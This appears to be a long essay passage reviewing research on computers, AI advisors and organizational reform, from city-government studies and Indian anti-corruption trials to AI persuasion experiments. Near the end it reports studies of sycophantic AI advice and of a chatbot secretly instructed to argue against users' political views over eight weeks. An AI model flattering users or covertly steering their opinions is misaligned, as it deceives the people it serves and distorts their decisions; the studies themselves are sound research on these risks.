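McElheran and colleagues traced part of the damage to changes in management practices. Old plants that adopted AI dropped practices that had been working, especially having ordinary employees review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. These practices had given workers who noticed a fault a way to get it fixed. McElheran and colleagues estimate that losing them explains roughly half of the fall in productivity at old plants. The share is closer to a third after allowing for how percentage losses compound.

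These plants changed a core technology and lost useful routines in the process, much as Hannan and Freeman would have expected. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "requires systemic change", which causes friction, particularly in established firms. Reformers who want AI to eliminate old procedures should be worried that the plants gave up procedures worth keeping.

Some 43 percent of the managers named cost as a barrier to adopting AI, 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, and 9 percent named employees' attitudes. Only about 1 percent mentioned uncertainty over regulation or standards. Unionized plants used more AI than others, which doesn't fit well with Olson's implication 7, that distributional coalitions slow new technology. Managers may not see their own reluctance as a barrier, so the survey can't rule out that self-interest slows adoption. But an AI advisor could plainly help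 managers find uses for AI.

Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than others, and young firms gained the most. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker over those four years.

These findings all concern AI that inspects parts or schedules machines. A manager can consult an AI advisor without changing the production line, so the early losses could be far smaller. The losses at old plants are more relevant once the manager acts on the advice and reorganizes the work.

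### Firms that competitors can replace, and agencies they can't

Even if old organizations change badly, an economy can renew itself by replacing them. Firms are routinely replaced because their customers leave and they run out of money. But a passport office has no competitor, so people unhappy with it still have to use it. A legislature sets its budget and may respond to poor results by increasing it.

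Government agencies do sometimes close, but the survivors aren't reliably the better agencies. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed fifty years later, which gave agencies a reputation for permanence. David Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997. But changes in political control were a major cause, so an agency may close because it was part of the opposing party's program rather than because it served people badly.

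A legislature can imitate competition by setting up a second agency or letting several contractors do the same work. AI could make this cheaper, since a small new office might handle as many applications as a large old one. Businesses might then choose whichever licensing office asked the fewest questions, which would weaken rules that protect the public. The old office's staff and clients would also have a strong reason to lobby against the new one. AI advice can help design the alternative, but the government has to authorize it.

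### New firms as the route to renewal

Newcomers to the aligner industry won all four times, but some of them were old companies. Canon was founded in 1937 and Nikon in 1917, and both had made cameras for decades. Because they were new to aligners, they had no habits left over from the previous design. Kasper, whose machine was inadequate, was only five years old when it built it. An old company may therefore be able to renew itself by entering a business where it has nothing to unlearn, even if it can't reform the business it is in.

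The manufacturing evidence favors young firms more clearly. McElheran and colleagues suggest that if AI disrupts mature companies most, it could eventually make industries less concentrated. Yet large firms adopt AI more often, and their other plants seem to benefit. Plants without AI had 40 percent higher output per worker if their firm used it elsewhere, according to the same method that produced the very large losses. A big company could try AI in a new plant, keep the old one running and spread what it learned. The growth figures also leave out firms that failed before 2021, which makes young firms look better than they should because so many new firms close. A 2 percent lead after four years would rarely drive an older rival out of business, although today's AI is far more capable and may give newcomers a larger lead.

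Replacement can favor organizations that are already big. *U.S. credit unions*, a later study of survival and growth, found that concentration rose mainly because large credit unions grew faster than small ones. Mergers removed many small credit unions but did little to increase concentration. If AI advisors cost little but work best with large private data sets, large organizations in other sectors could also outgrow small ones, and weak organizations would be replaced by stronger established ones.

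Where newcomers can enter freely and customers can easily switch, as in software or business services, renewal still seems more likely to come from new AI-based firms than from reform of old ones. A new firm doesn't have to unlearn old routines while serving existing customers. Entry is much less promising in a licensed trade, such as tax advice with a compulsory stamp, where the law has to change before competition can have any effect. Most government work has no market to enter, so renewal depends on reforming the old agency or getting a legislature to replace it.

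## Surveys and case studies of computers in government and firms

An agency that no competitor can replace has to change from the inside, and people have hoped since the 1950s that computers would make this easier. In 1958, the American management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies would need far fewer middle managers by the 1980s. Middle managers at the time mostly made routine decisions and carried information between executives and workers, and Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to do both jobs. Most of the remaining middle managers would move down into more routine work and a few would move up into top management, changing the company's shape from a pyramid to an hourglass.

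Middle managers' jobs often depend on existing procedures. If computers had eliminated those jobs automatically, technology could have reduced one source of sclerosis without anyone having to win a political fight.

### Sixteen studies that disagreed

Kraemer and King (2003) point out in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* that firms became leaner at all levels but never took on the expected hourglass shape, with few managers in the middle. For a long time researchers disagreed about whether computers reduced or increased the number of middle managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed 16 studies. Seven pointed to a reduction and nine to an increase, but only half of the 16 looked directly at numbers of managers or layers. The rest examined changes in authority or in managers' work, from which one can only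 infer what happened to the number of managers.

Whisler studied 19 insurance companies and found that computers had removed levels of management. In a shoe company, by contrast, new systems coincided with 17 percent fewer clerks and over 22 percent more managers. The number of managers can grow partly because computers produce more figures to interpret, and partly because managers with less routine work can take on other tasks. In 53 state employment agencies, automation freed time at the lowest level of management, and managers at each higher level then passed some of their work down.

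Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggested that the result depends largely on who controls the computers. Top managers want to save money and stop relying on subordinates who can withhold or slant information, so they use computers to replace those subordinates. Middle managers' pay and status depend on the size of their units, so they use computing projects to acquire staff and equipment.

One case study examined a gas company, referred to as Energy Inc., where top managers controlled computing. The company had a near-monopoly until the government deregulated its industry in 1986. Most of the software that later helped the company cut middle managers was already running by then, but top managers did not use it for that purpose until competitors arrived and profits fell. Between 1988 and 1991, the number of middle managers dropped from 173 to 155, while total staff rose from 1,318 to 1,397. In one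 department, a new system let the head of operations see data that the appliance section's middle managers had handled. Two years later, the company laid those managers off.

### Who gained influence in city governments

Much of the best evidence comes from American cities. *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer, is a long account of computing in city government. Kraemer and Dutton had already published results from 42 cities in *The interests served by technological reform* (1979), which compared five predictions about who would gain influence from computers: professional managers, technical experts, elected politicians, all three together, or whoever was already in control.

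Investigators spent an average of about three person-weeks in each city in 1976. They interviewed officials, studied records and judged whether computing had changed each type of official's influence. Planners, who were the technical experts in this study, and top managers each gained influence in about 27 percent of the cities. Mayors gained influence in 19 percent and department heads in 18 percent. City councils did worst, gaining influence in 5 percent of the cities and losing it in 20 percent.

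A gain for the manager did not usually come with a gain for the mayor or the planners in the same city, so these averages do not mean that most officials shared the benefit. The reinforcement finding is that computing tended to strengthen the manager in cities run by an appointed manager, the mayor in cities run by a strong mayor, and departments and planners in larger cities, where departments had more independence.

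The evidence for it is suggestive but not very strong. The investigators judged changes in influence from a single visit, and knowing who ran a city may have affected their opinion of who had gained. The effects were also small. Each type of official made general use of data banks, the systems that held facts about the city's people and economy, in only about a tenth of the cities. The balance of power may have stayed the same partly because officials rarely used computers to make policy.

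Reinforcement can also help reform. A city manager who gains power over the departments can use it to abolish a procedure that one of them has protected for years. City councils' loss of power is more worrying, because a council is where residents can challenge both the manager and the departments. Many of these councils had no staff to do analysis.

### Reforms that computers could not start

Kraemer and King reviewed about thirty-five years of research, much of it their own, and concluded that computers help with administrative reform only where people already expect and want it. In the 1970s the US government and many states and cities paid for systems that would let local welfare agencies share information about clients and services. The systems were also supposed to make it easier to merge agencies and compare their performance. The local agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and the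 effort collapsed.

Centralized accounting systems did better. They often made finance directors and department heads reveal old practices that fell short of professional standards. But reformers had been arguing for central budgets since the early twentieth century, so centralization already had powerful supporters. Santa Monica, California, also succeeded with an electronic network where residents could discuss city business, but the city had a strong tradition of public participation.

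When the political scientist Jane Fountain began studying the internet in US federal agencies, she expected it to overwhelm old structures. According to Kraemer and King, she found that even the most innovative uses typically left the underlying political relationships intact.

Kraemer and King accept that most of their evidence predates the 1990s. They argue that it still applies because the studies examined how organizations used computers rather than the features of particular machines. This is persuasive about managers' motives, since a department head in 2003 wanted to keep a budget as much as one in 1975 did. It is less persuasive about outsiders, who had no access to a city's mainframe but could later use the internet.

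They also question whether government needs the reform that enthusiasts want. If they are right, some of the arrangements that computers strengthened were worth keeping.

### Middle managers in 155 cities

The 1993 review led to a more exact prediction, which depends on who decides about computing and who makes the organization's other important decisions. The second factor matters because it determines what middle managers do. When people at the top decide nearly everything, middle managers mostly pass on information and apply fixed rules, which a computer can do. A computer can replace less of their work when they make decisions of their own.

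| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Other decisions made at the top | Clear fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| Other decisions made lower down | Small fall | Clear rise |

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997), in *Middle Management Downsizing*, surveyed 155 city governments. More computing was associated with fewer middle managers in cities that centralized authority and with more in cities that did not. They concluded that the effect of computing depended fundamentally on who controlled decisions about it, whose interests it served, and what work middle managers did.

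This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed. If computing eliminated ten management jobs in each of fifty centralized cities and created ten in each of fifty others, a study of all hundred would find no effect on average. A study of AI advisors could miss opposite effects in the same way if it did not record who had chosen the advisors and for what purpose.

The survey shows only a correlation. For example, a city manager who had already decided to shrink the departments might first take control of their computers. Researchers would have to follow the same cities over time to find out what came first.

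### Two California cities, 1985 to 1995

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002), in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, studied two fast-growing California cities, which they call New City and Old City. They conducted 73 interviews between 1985 and 1995 and checked them against budgets and other documents from every year. In both cities, an appointed manager ran the government and the head of computing reported to that manager, so the earlier theory would predict cuts in middle management.

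New City invested heavily in computing and linked its systems. Old City spent less and had separate programs that shared data poorly. Its managers could wait fifteen days after the end of a budget period for figures that were by then a month old.

| | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New City: middle managers | 88 | 113 | 69 |
| New City: other employees | 506 | 674 | 490 |
| New City: computer applications | 105 | 128 | 138 |
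| Old City: middle managers | 88 | 94 | 71 |
| Old City: other employees | 593 | 703 | 636 |
| Old City: computer applications | 91 | 96 | 102 |

The timing shows that computing didn't trigger the cuts. New City added 23 applications between 1985 and 1990, when revenue was growing, and gained 25 middle managers. In the next five years it added only 10 more applications and lost 44 middle managers. During that period a recession reduced sales tax revenue, and California's state government took some of the cities' funding. Old City cut its staff under the same pressure, with much less help from computers.

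New City's manager said that the city could absorb lost revenue during the 1980s, but by the early 1990s "this was no longer possible". *The Impact of Information Technology on City Government in the United States* (Kraemer, Dedrick and King, 1995) draws a similar conclusion from the survey of 155 cities. Middle management grows in the normal course of bureaucracy, but usually shrinks only after a large outside shock. A recession is a mild version of the upheavals that Olson thought necessary to clear away old interest groups.

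Computing made New City's job cuts easier to carry out. Middle managers in three departments used to coordinate street repairs, sewer work and tree trimming by hand. A new mapping system scheduled these tasks in the right order and sent each department its instructions. After top managers simulated the effect on services and costs, the city merged the three departments into two, and the number of middle managers in them fell from 58 to 31 in five years. A new budget system let the city manager watch each department's spending directly, which removed the need for two positions.

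In Old City, by contrast, hand-held computers reduced water-meter readers' errors, but the city still had four meter readers afterward. A senior assistant to the city manager said that computing had nothing to do with the cuts, and that new systems had forced the city to hire specialists to run them.

From 1990 to 1995, the number of middle managers fell by 39 percent in New City and 24 percent in Old City. But New City had added many more in the preceding boom, so the reductions over the whole decade were closer, at 22 and 19 percent. The difference between the cities is clearer after accounting for population growth. New City went from about 7.4 employees per thousand residents to 4.5, while Old City went from 7.2 to 5.9, even though Old City's revenue per resident fell further.

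Two cities are too few to separate the effect of computers from that of a more capable city manager. Old City also contracted out vehicle maintenance, building maintenance and printing, so some of the work continued under another employer. The study counts jobs, but a smaller staff is not necessarily more adaptable, since a city can lose a third of its managers and keep every permit rule they administered.

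Some changes were partly for show. In the late 1980s New City used a dispatching system to move two senior police assistants from records to the front desk. The city manager said that moving a few people had some effect on services but a far greater political effect, because it made the city look in control and kept the press and public "at bay". An AI advisor could provide similar evidence of reform to an official who wanted to avoid larger reforms.

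### Knowing the answer or asking the boss

In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (working paper 2013, journal article 2014), Bloom, Garicano and colleagues argue that computers have two opposite effects on who makes decisions in a firm, a distinction the city studies missed. Information technology moves decisions down to people by making it easier for them to find things out for themselves, while communication technology moves decisions up by making it easier to ask a superior.

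They illustrate this with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on war and peace because asking the government at home was so slow. Today the government can call the ambassador. A nurse, on the other hand, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because the information is easy to look up.

In their model, employees learn to solve the most common problems and ask a manager about the rest. Suppose a type of problem comes up f times a year, each question takes h hours of the manager's time, and an hour of that time costs w. Asking then costs f × h × w a year. If learning to solve the problem costs a, the employee should learn when:

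a < f × h × w

Say a plant manager faces the same decision ten times a year. Each call to headquarters costs $500, and learning to make the decision well costs $3,000. Asking would cost $5,000, so the manager should learn. If better communication cuts the cost of each call to $200, asking costs only $2,000 and headquarters should decide. If software then cuts the cost of learning to $1,000, the manager should make the decision again.

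Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers phoned plant managers in 2006 and asked how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. A separate commercial survey recorded each firm's software.

The results matched the theory. Plant managers had more freedom where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that keeps records of orders, stock, staff and finances in one system. Production workers had more freedom where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Both groups had less freedom where the firm had an intranet, a private network connecting its offices and plants.

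Firms that already trust their plant managers may be more likely to buy them planning software, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town that is home to the first big supplier of such software. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have the software, for reasons that presumably had little to do with how they treated plant managers. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications costs between countries. Both methods strengthened the results. The methods could still mislead if, for instance, firms near Walldorf also had a tradition of independent plant managers.

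The main rival explanations do not fit this evidence well. Under either one, both kinds of technology should move decisions in the same direction, to lower levels if computers mattered because they helped units coordinate, or to higher levels if they mattered because they let headquarters see what subordinates were doing.

An AI advisor can shift decisions both down and up a hierarchy. A benefits clerk who can ask it what the law allows has less need to consult a supervisor. But a minister can have the same system summarize every decision the clerks made last week, and then start making those decisions personally. The model also suggests a third possibility. If the AI advisor takes over the supervisor's role of answering questions, asking takes almost no effort, so the clerk has little reason to learn anything. This is close to the loss of skill that Hartzog and Silbey fear.

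The city studies and the firm studies can be reconciled. The people in control choose which technology to buy, so a headquarters that wants to keep its authority can pay for a network and leave the plants without good planning software. But once a network or planning software is in place, it changes which tasks are easy for everyone who uses it, sometimes in ways the buyer did not intend.

### Tax software and free filing

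Software can also create a new group with a reason to defend complicated rules. American taxpayers have to work out what they owe, and companies such as Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block sell programs that do it for them. In 2002, after the Bush administration proposed free online filing, some of these companies agreed to offer free software to people with lower incomes. In return, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) promised not to offer a competing service.

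Few people used the free software. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2019 that Intuit had hidden its free version from search engines. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration estimated in 2020 that more than 14 million taxpayers who qualified for free filing may have paid to file. The IRS withdrew its promise at the end of 2019, and H&R Block and Intuit later left the program.

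In 2024 the IRS opened its own free tax-filing service, Direct File, to people with fairly simple returns in 12 states. It expanded to 25 states in 2025, when nearly 300,000 people used it. The tax-preparation industry lobbied against it throughout. In November 2025 the IRS told the states it would not offer Direct File in the 2026 filing season. Lobbying may not have decided this, since many Republicans also objected to the cost and to the idea of the tax collector preparing people's returns.

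The companies clearly fought a free public alternative. It is less clear whether they made the tax law more complicated, since Congress readily does that for other reasons. But a simpler law would make their products less valuable.

This case complicates Molden's prediction that AI will weaken the lobby for complex taxes by taking away the consultants' income. Tax software took over work that people had paid accountants to do, but the income went to a few large companies, which by Olson's reasoning can organize more easily than thousands of small accounting offices. An AI company that made its money by guiding builders through planning rules would have a similar reason to keep the rules difficult.

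### Word processors and the length of documents

Many people believe that word processors made laws, regulations and official reports longer, but no study appears to have measured the net effect. Word processors could plausibly lengthen these documents because drafters can paste in old clauses and add paragraphs without retyping the page. They also make repetition easier to find and delete.

Long-run growth in page counts would not settle whether word processors made documents longer, because legislatures have also given agencies more to regulate and courts have demanded fuller explanations of agency decisions. A good test would compare offices that did similar work but bought word processors in different years, and check whether each office's documents grew longer soon after the purchase.

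The research on city governments might have produced such a test, since Kraemer and King say that offices used their early microcomputers extensively for word processing. But they treated this use as marginal to the core work of government, and they report that systematic research on the effects of computers in government almost disappeared after the 1980s. The effects of word processing, an important precedent for AI drafting, therefore went largely unmeasured. Agencies could avoid repeating this by keeping dated drafts from before and after they adopt AI.

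### From processing records to giving advice

Computers in the older studies mostly kept records. Kraemer and King found that governments gained mainly from automating bills, payments and payrolls. A payroll system applies the pay rules it is given and cannot suggest that one of them is pointless. An AI advisor can ask why a permit needs four signatures, look up how often the fourth person refused a permit, and draft a procedure that requires three. It can therefore propose a reform that nobody in the organization has thought of, though somebody there still has to adopt it.

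AI advisors also differ in cost. New City was spending about $2.5 million a year on computing by 1990, and only the people who controlled its budget could decide what the computers did. A council member or neighborhood group can use an AI advisor without the city manager's approval. Computing may have weakened city councils partly because they had nobody to analyze the data, which an AI advisor could do. Councils would still depend on the manager and the departments for records. So the reinforcement finding seems most likely to hold for AI that an organization buys and connects to its own files, and least likely for AI that outsiders use on public information.

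Middle managers are also less protected from AI advisors than they were from earlier computers. The 1993 review predicted that computers would spare people whose judgments could not be reduced to fixed rules. AI advisors can help with many such judgments, so top managers could replace more of middle managers' work than they could in 1990. Middle managers who choose the AI themselves still have the same reasons to use it to enlarge their units.

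The delay between installing a system and using it to make cuts will probably also occur with AI advisors, because it came from managers' reluctance to start a fight they could avoid. Energy Inc. and New City both had much of the necessary software for years before they lost money and used it to remove managers. An organization that adopts AI advisors while its budget is growing may look unchanged, or even hire more people, until its next financial crisis.

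## Controlled experiments with digital systems and AI advice

In surveys of city governments, it is hard to separate the effect of computers from the effect of their buyers' plans. Randomized trials avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which places or people get a new system. Two of the largest trials took place in India, in a public works program that officials were stealing from.

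The program guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials could steal by claiming wages for work nobody had done, or by paying workers less than they had earned. If a worker earned 100 rupees, an official might record 150, pay the worker 90 and keep the other 60.

### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an experiment, run with the government of Andhra Pradesh, on payment cards that checked each worker's fingerprints. The researchers randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the cards. Under the old system, workers collected their wages from a post office, which was often far away. Many gave their documents to the official who ran the worksite and let him collect the cash. Under the new system, banks sent the money to locally hired women,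 who paid the workers in their own village.

After two years, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the cards. Leakage, the share of the money that never reached the workers, still fell by 41 percent, from roughly 31 percent of wage spending to 18 percent. Workers received their pay 6 to 10 days sooner. Their earnings from the program rose by 24 percent while government spending stayed the same, apparently because officials who could no longer collect wages for work that was never done arranged more real work.

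The technology and the reorganization seem to have had different effects. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards got their money as quickly as people with them, so the faster payments probably came from using banks and local staff. Leakage fell only among people with cards. This comparison is weaker than the main one because cards were not randomly assigned within villages.

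Local officials sometimes tried to influence who got the job of handing out the money, or to delay the project by pointing to the problems it caused for workers. They also reported far more bad stories than good ones to political leaders, and in 2013 the state nearly abandoned the cards. Muralidharan and colleagues report that it kept them partly because of the trial's results and a survey in which 90 percent of the program's workers who had used or enrolled for the cards preferred the new system. The researchers cite Olson here because a few officials each lost a lot while millions of workers each gained a little.

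They also suspect that the reform survived because it was incomplete. The state kept paying people who had no card. This left a loophole for fraud, but nobody lost wages over a faulty fingerprint reader. Dishonest officials could still profit from running worksites, so they had less reason to fight the reform or stop offering work.

### Direct release of funds in Bihar

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested a different change to the same program in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Village councils there received money in advance. When it ran out, they had to ask for more through two higher levels of officials, who could take a share of whatever the village officials stole. The year before the trial, the state had told district officials to refill a council's account whenever it fell below 100,000 rupees, but they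 ignored the instruction and kept bargaining over each request.

The reform removed both levels from the process. A village official entered the workers' names and what each had earned, and the state's system released the money automatically. Auditors could then check the names while people still remembered who had worked. The researchers randomly chose 69 of 195 administrative blocks for the new system, in an area with 33 million people. It was uncertain whether theft would fall, because village officials who no longer had to share their takings with superiors might have decided to steal more.

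Spending fell by 24 percent. A survey of 9,670 households found no sign that people had less work, so most of the reduction probably came from less theft. The researchers also checked the names of supposed workers against a census, and estimated that the number of invented workers had fallen by 5 percent. The median program official declared about 14 percent less wealth in the reformed blocks than in the others.

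However, workers waited longer for their pay. In the first four months, the average wait was 70 days under the old system and about 46 days longer under the new one. The wait grew because village officials put off traveling to the block office to enter the data, and the bank let small payment requests pile up before processing them.

The officials lobbied hard against the reform, and Bihar dropped it after seven months. By then the state knew only that spending had fallen and delays had grown, which the officials presented as proof that the new rules were destroying the program. The household survey that could have tested this claim began a month after the cancellation. Bihar's government also had little to gain from reducing theft, because the national government paid for the program and kept the savings.

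The national government was already encouraging other states to adopt a similar system, and it used the trial's results to argue for extending the system to nearly the whole country in 2015. In this version, officials entered the data only once and the money went straight to workers' accounts. Spending on wages fell by 19 percent and stayed lower for several years, so officials did not quickly find a way around the system. There was no household survey this time to confirm that the money saved had previously been stolen. One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, had also helped design the Bihar reform as head of the state's rural development department.

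### What the officials' resistance means for AI advice

Both Indian systems changed who handled the money, which an AI advisor cannot do by itself, and neither gave anyone advice. The ignored instruction in Bihar is closer to what an advisor could produce. The state had correctly identified the problem and told district officials what to do, but nothing changed until it took the decision away from them. The results also fit the reinforcement finding, because governments that already controlled the budget gained power over local officials, and in this case that power reduced theft.

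The two reforms give some support to Shulman's argument that leaders need a way to check what their subordinates tell them. In both states, officials with something to lose were the main source of bad news about the reform. Andhra Pradesh had independent evidence when it decided, and Bihar did not. But two cases prove little, the cards also had satisfied users and strong backing from senior officials, and the claim that the evidence mattered comes from the researchers who produced it.

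An AI advisor might have helped Bihar's leaders in 2013 by pointing out that lower spending could mean less theft, and by proposing a way to test this. It could also have compared the payment records with census names much faster than a small team. But somebody would still have had to visit the villages and ask people whether they had worked. Reformers who expect resistance should therefore start collecting such evidence before the reform begins.

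### AI advice to business owners in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, tested AI advice itself in a trial in Kenya. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners in 2023 and randomly gave 322 of them an AI assistant. The assistant was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and owners could ask it anything through WhatsApp. The others received a training guide. The researchers tracked both groups' sales and profits for no more than three months.

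On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses performed below the median before the trial lost nearly 10 percent of their revenue and profit, while those above the median gained about 15 percent. The loss is better established than the gain, which could be due to chance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear.

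Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that they followed different suggestions. Struggling owners more often chose generic advice to cut prices or buy advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Successful owners chose ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

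So the advice changed what people did, not just how fast they did it. It does not seem to have changed how they managed their businesses more generally. The researchers had planned in advance to test for effects on management practices, innovation, technology use and several similar measures, and found no clear effects after correcting for the number of tests.

The owners all wanted to make more money, and nobody had to give up a privilege for the advice to work. The trial therefore tested whether AI advice helps people who lack knowledge, which is an easier part of reversing sclerosis than getting people to give up privileges. The advice helped only owners who could already tell good ideas from bad ones. If the same is true in politics, AI advice will help an experienced trade association that can pick out the one useful amendment from twenty suggestions, but not a new tenants' group that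 spends its first year on petitions council members ignore.

GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models, and it had only the information the owners typed in. A current AI advisor with access to a shop's accounts could calculate that a price cut would wipe out its profit. That might protect inexperienced users from the worst suggestions. It would help a tenants' group with no records to share less than it would help an association with twenty years of files.

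### Advice that agrees with its user

An AI advisor can also do harm by telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received flattering advice about a conflict with someone else were less willing to repair it than people who received more candid advice. Yet they rated the AI's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's perspective, which may be why its users were less willing to make peace. The experiments measured people's intentions in personal disputes, so they do not show directly how a manager would treat a complaint about a procedure.

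If flattery has a similar effect in the workplace, it would help keep old rules in place. When a department head asks whether an approval procedure is worth keeping, a flattering AI advisor might list the mistakes it has caught and leave out the applicants who gave up after waiting three months. The department head would then be more confident in the procedure but no better informed, even without intending to protect it. Polaroid's managers had employees who argued with them about film, but a manager who relies on a flattering AI advisor may hear fewer such arguments.

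Letting users choose their own advisors makes this worse. If people trust flattering AI more, a company that lets each department choose its AI advisor may end up with flattering ones. Shulman's plan for checking on subordinates needs an advisor that is honest with its user, but the users who most need such an advisor may not want one. A chief executive could choose a more candid system for the departments, but would be tempted to choose a flattering one for the executive office.

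Flattery can also weaken the incumbents who receive it. A trade association that believes its license is popular will prepare badly for a campaign against it, and a company that thinks its old product is safe may lose its customers. Flattered incumbents may therefore fall sooner where rivals can replace them. A passport office has no rival, so flattery would only make it slower to change.

Developers revise their models often, so a result from 2025 may not hold for current models. An organization can test its own AI advisor by describing the same procedure twice, once as the manager who runs it and once as an applicant who has been waiting for months. If the facts are the same but the recommendation changes with the speaker, the advisor is adjusting its advice to suit the user. The organization should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

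### AI against professional persuaders

Interest groups need to persuade others as well as choose a strategy, and AI is now very good at persuasion in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the British public chat about a policy with either an AI system or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

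The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, who themselves moved it by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The debaters had chosen the topics, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

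The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

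These results weaken the hope that cheap AI advocacy will favor the side with the better case, because defenders of a harmful rule can produce 37 claims as easily as its critics can. But participants in these experiments heard only one side and had little time to check the claims. A legislator usually hears from both sides, has staff, and can ask an AI advisor which claims are false. The experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain after a good rebuttal.

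In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average than those who chatted about something else, while those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour.

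The donation result is relevant to free-riding, which Olson thought large groups needed selective incentives to overcome. People who give to Save the Children get nothing in return, yet a ten-minute conversation persuaded them to give more. A consumer group could use AI in the same way, at far less cost than hiring canvassers, to ask shoppers for $10 each toward a campaign against sugar import limits.

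A lobby needs dues every year, but the effect on giving did not last. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The AI's effect on policy opinions also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. An AI system can ask again at little cost, but people who get such requests from every cause may stop answering. An established union or trade association that collects dues automatically doesn't have to persuade its members again each year.

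Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways AI persuasion could concentrate power. Rich organizations might get better systems than others, or the companies that build the systems might decide which positions the systems will argue for. The second could happen even if everyone had equal access. If every major model refused to write in favor of a particular reform, its supporters would lack help that their opponents had. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals, as some groups already try to do in real campaigns.

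### Eight weeks of covert argument

AI companies could also secretly try to influence their users, a danger that Carvalho and Shulman both raised. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a mild form of this on 3,160 American voters.

The researchers built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used a normal chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

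The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Covert argument failed partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to make it. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. But the argument also did little to persuade the users it reached, who moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings saw the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.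 A passing mention may be too weak, since the chatbot typically spent about 54 words on a basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it.

A company trying to turn the public against a new regulation would therefore have trouble doing it quietly. This should reduce the fear that AI suppliers could protect themselves by slowly changing public opinion. The 1-point shift could still decide a close vote, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive than the one in this trial, which relied on written instructions alone.

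The result is less reassuring about advice to officials. An official who spends an afternoon asking an AI advisor how to regulate AI companies has raised the subject and wants long, detailed answers, so the advisor has many chances to argue at length. In a smaller test that resembles this more closely, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media favorably to some of them. This one task moved opinion about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Officials who know their field well should be harder to sway. They can also compare answers from competing companies' models before they act.

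### A trial with rival groups

None of these trials gave AI advice to organized groups on opposite sides of a dispute. They also ended long before the kind of coalitions Olson described could form. The Indian card trial compared subdistricts for about two years, the Bihar trial lasted seven months, and the Kenyan owners had their assistant for one season.

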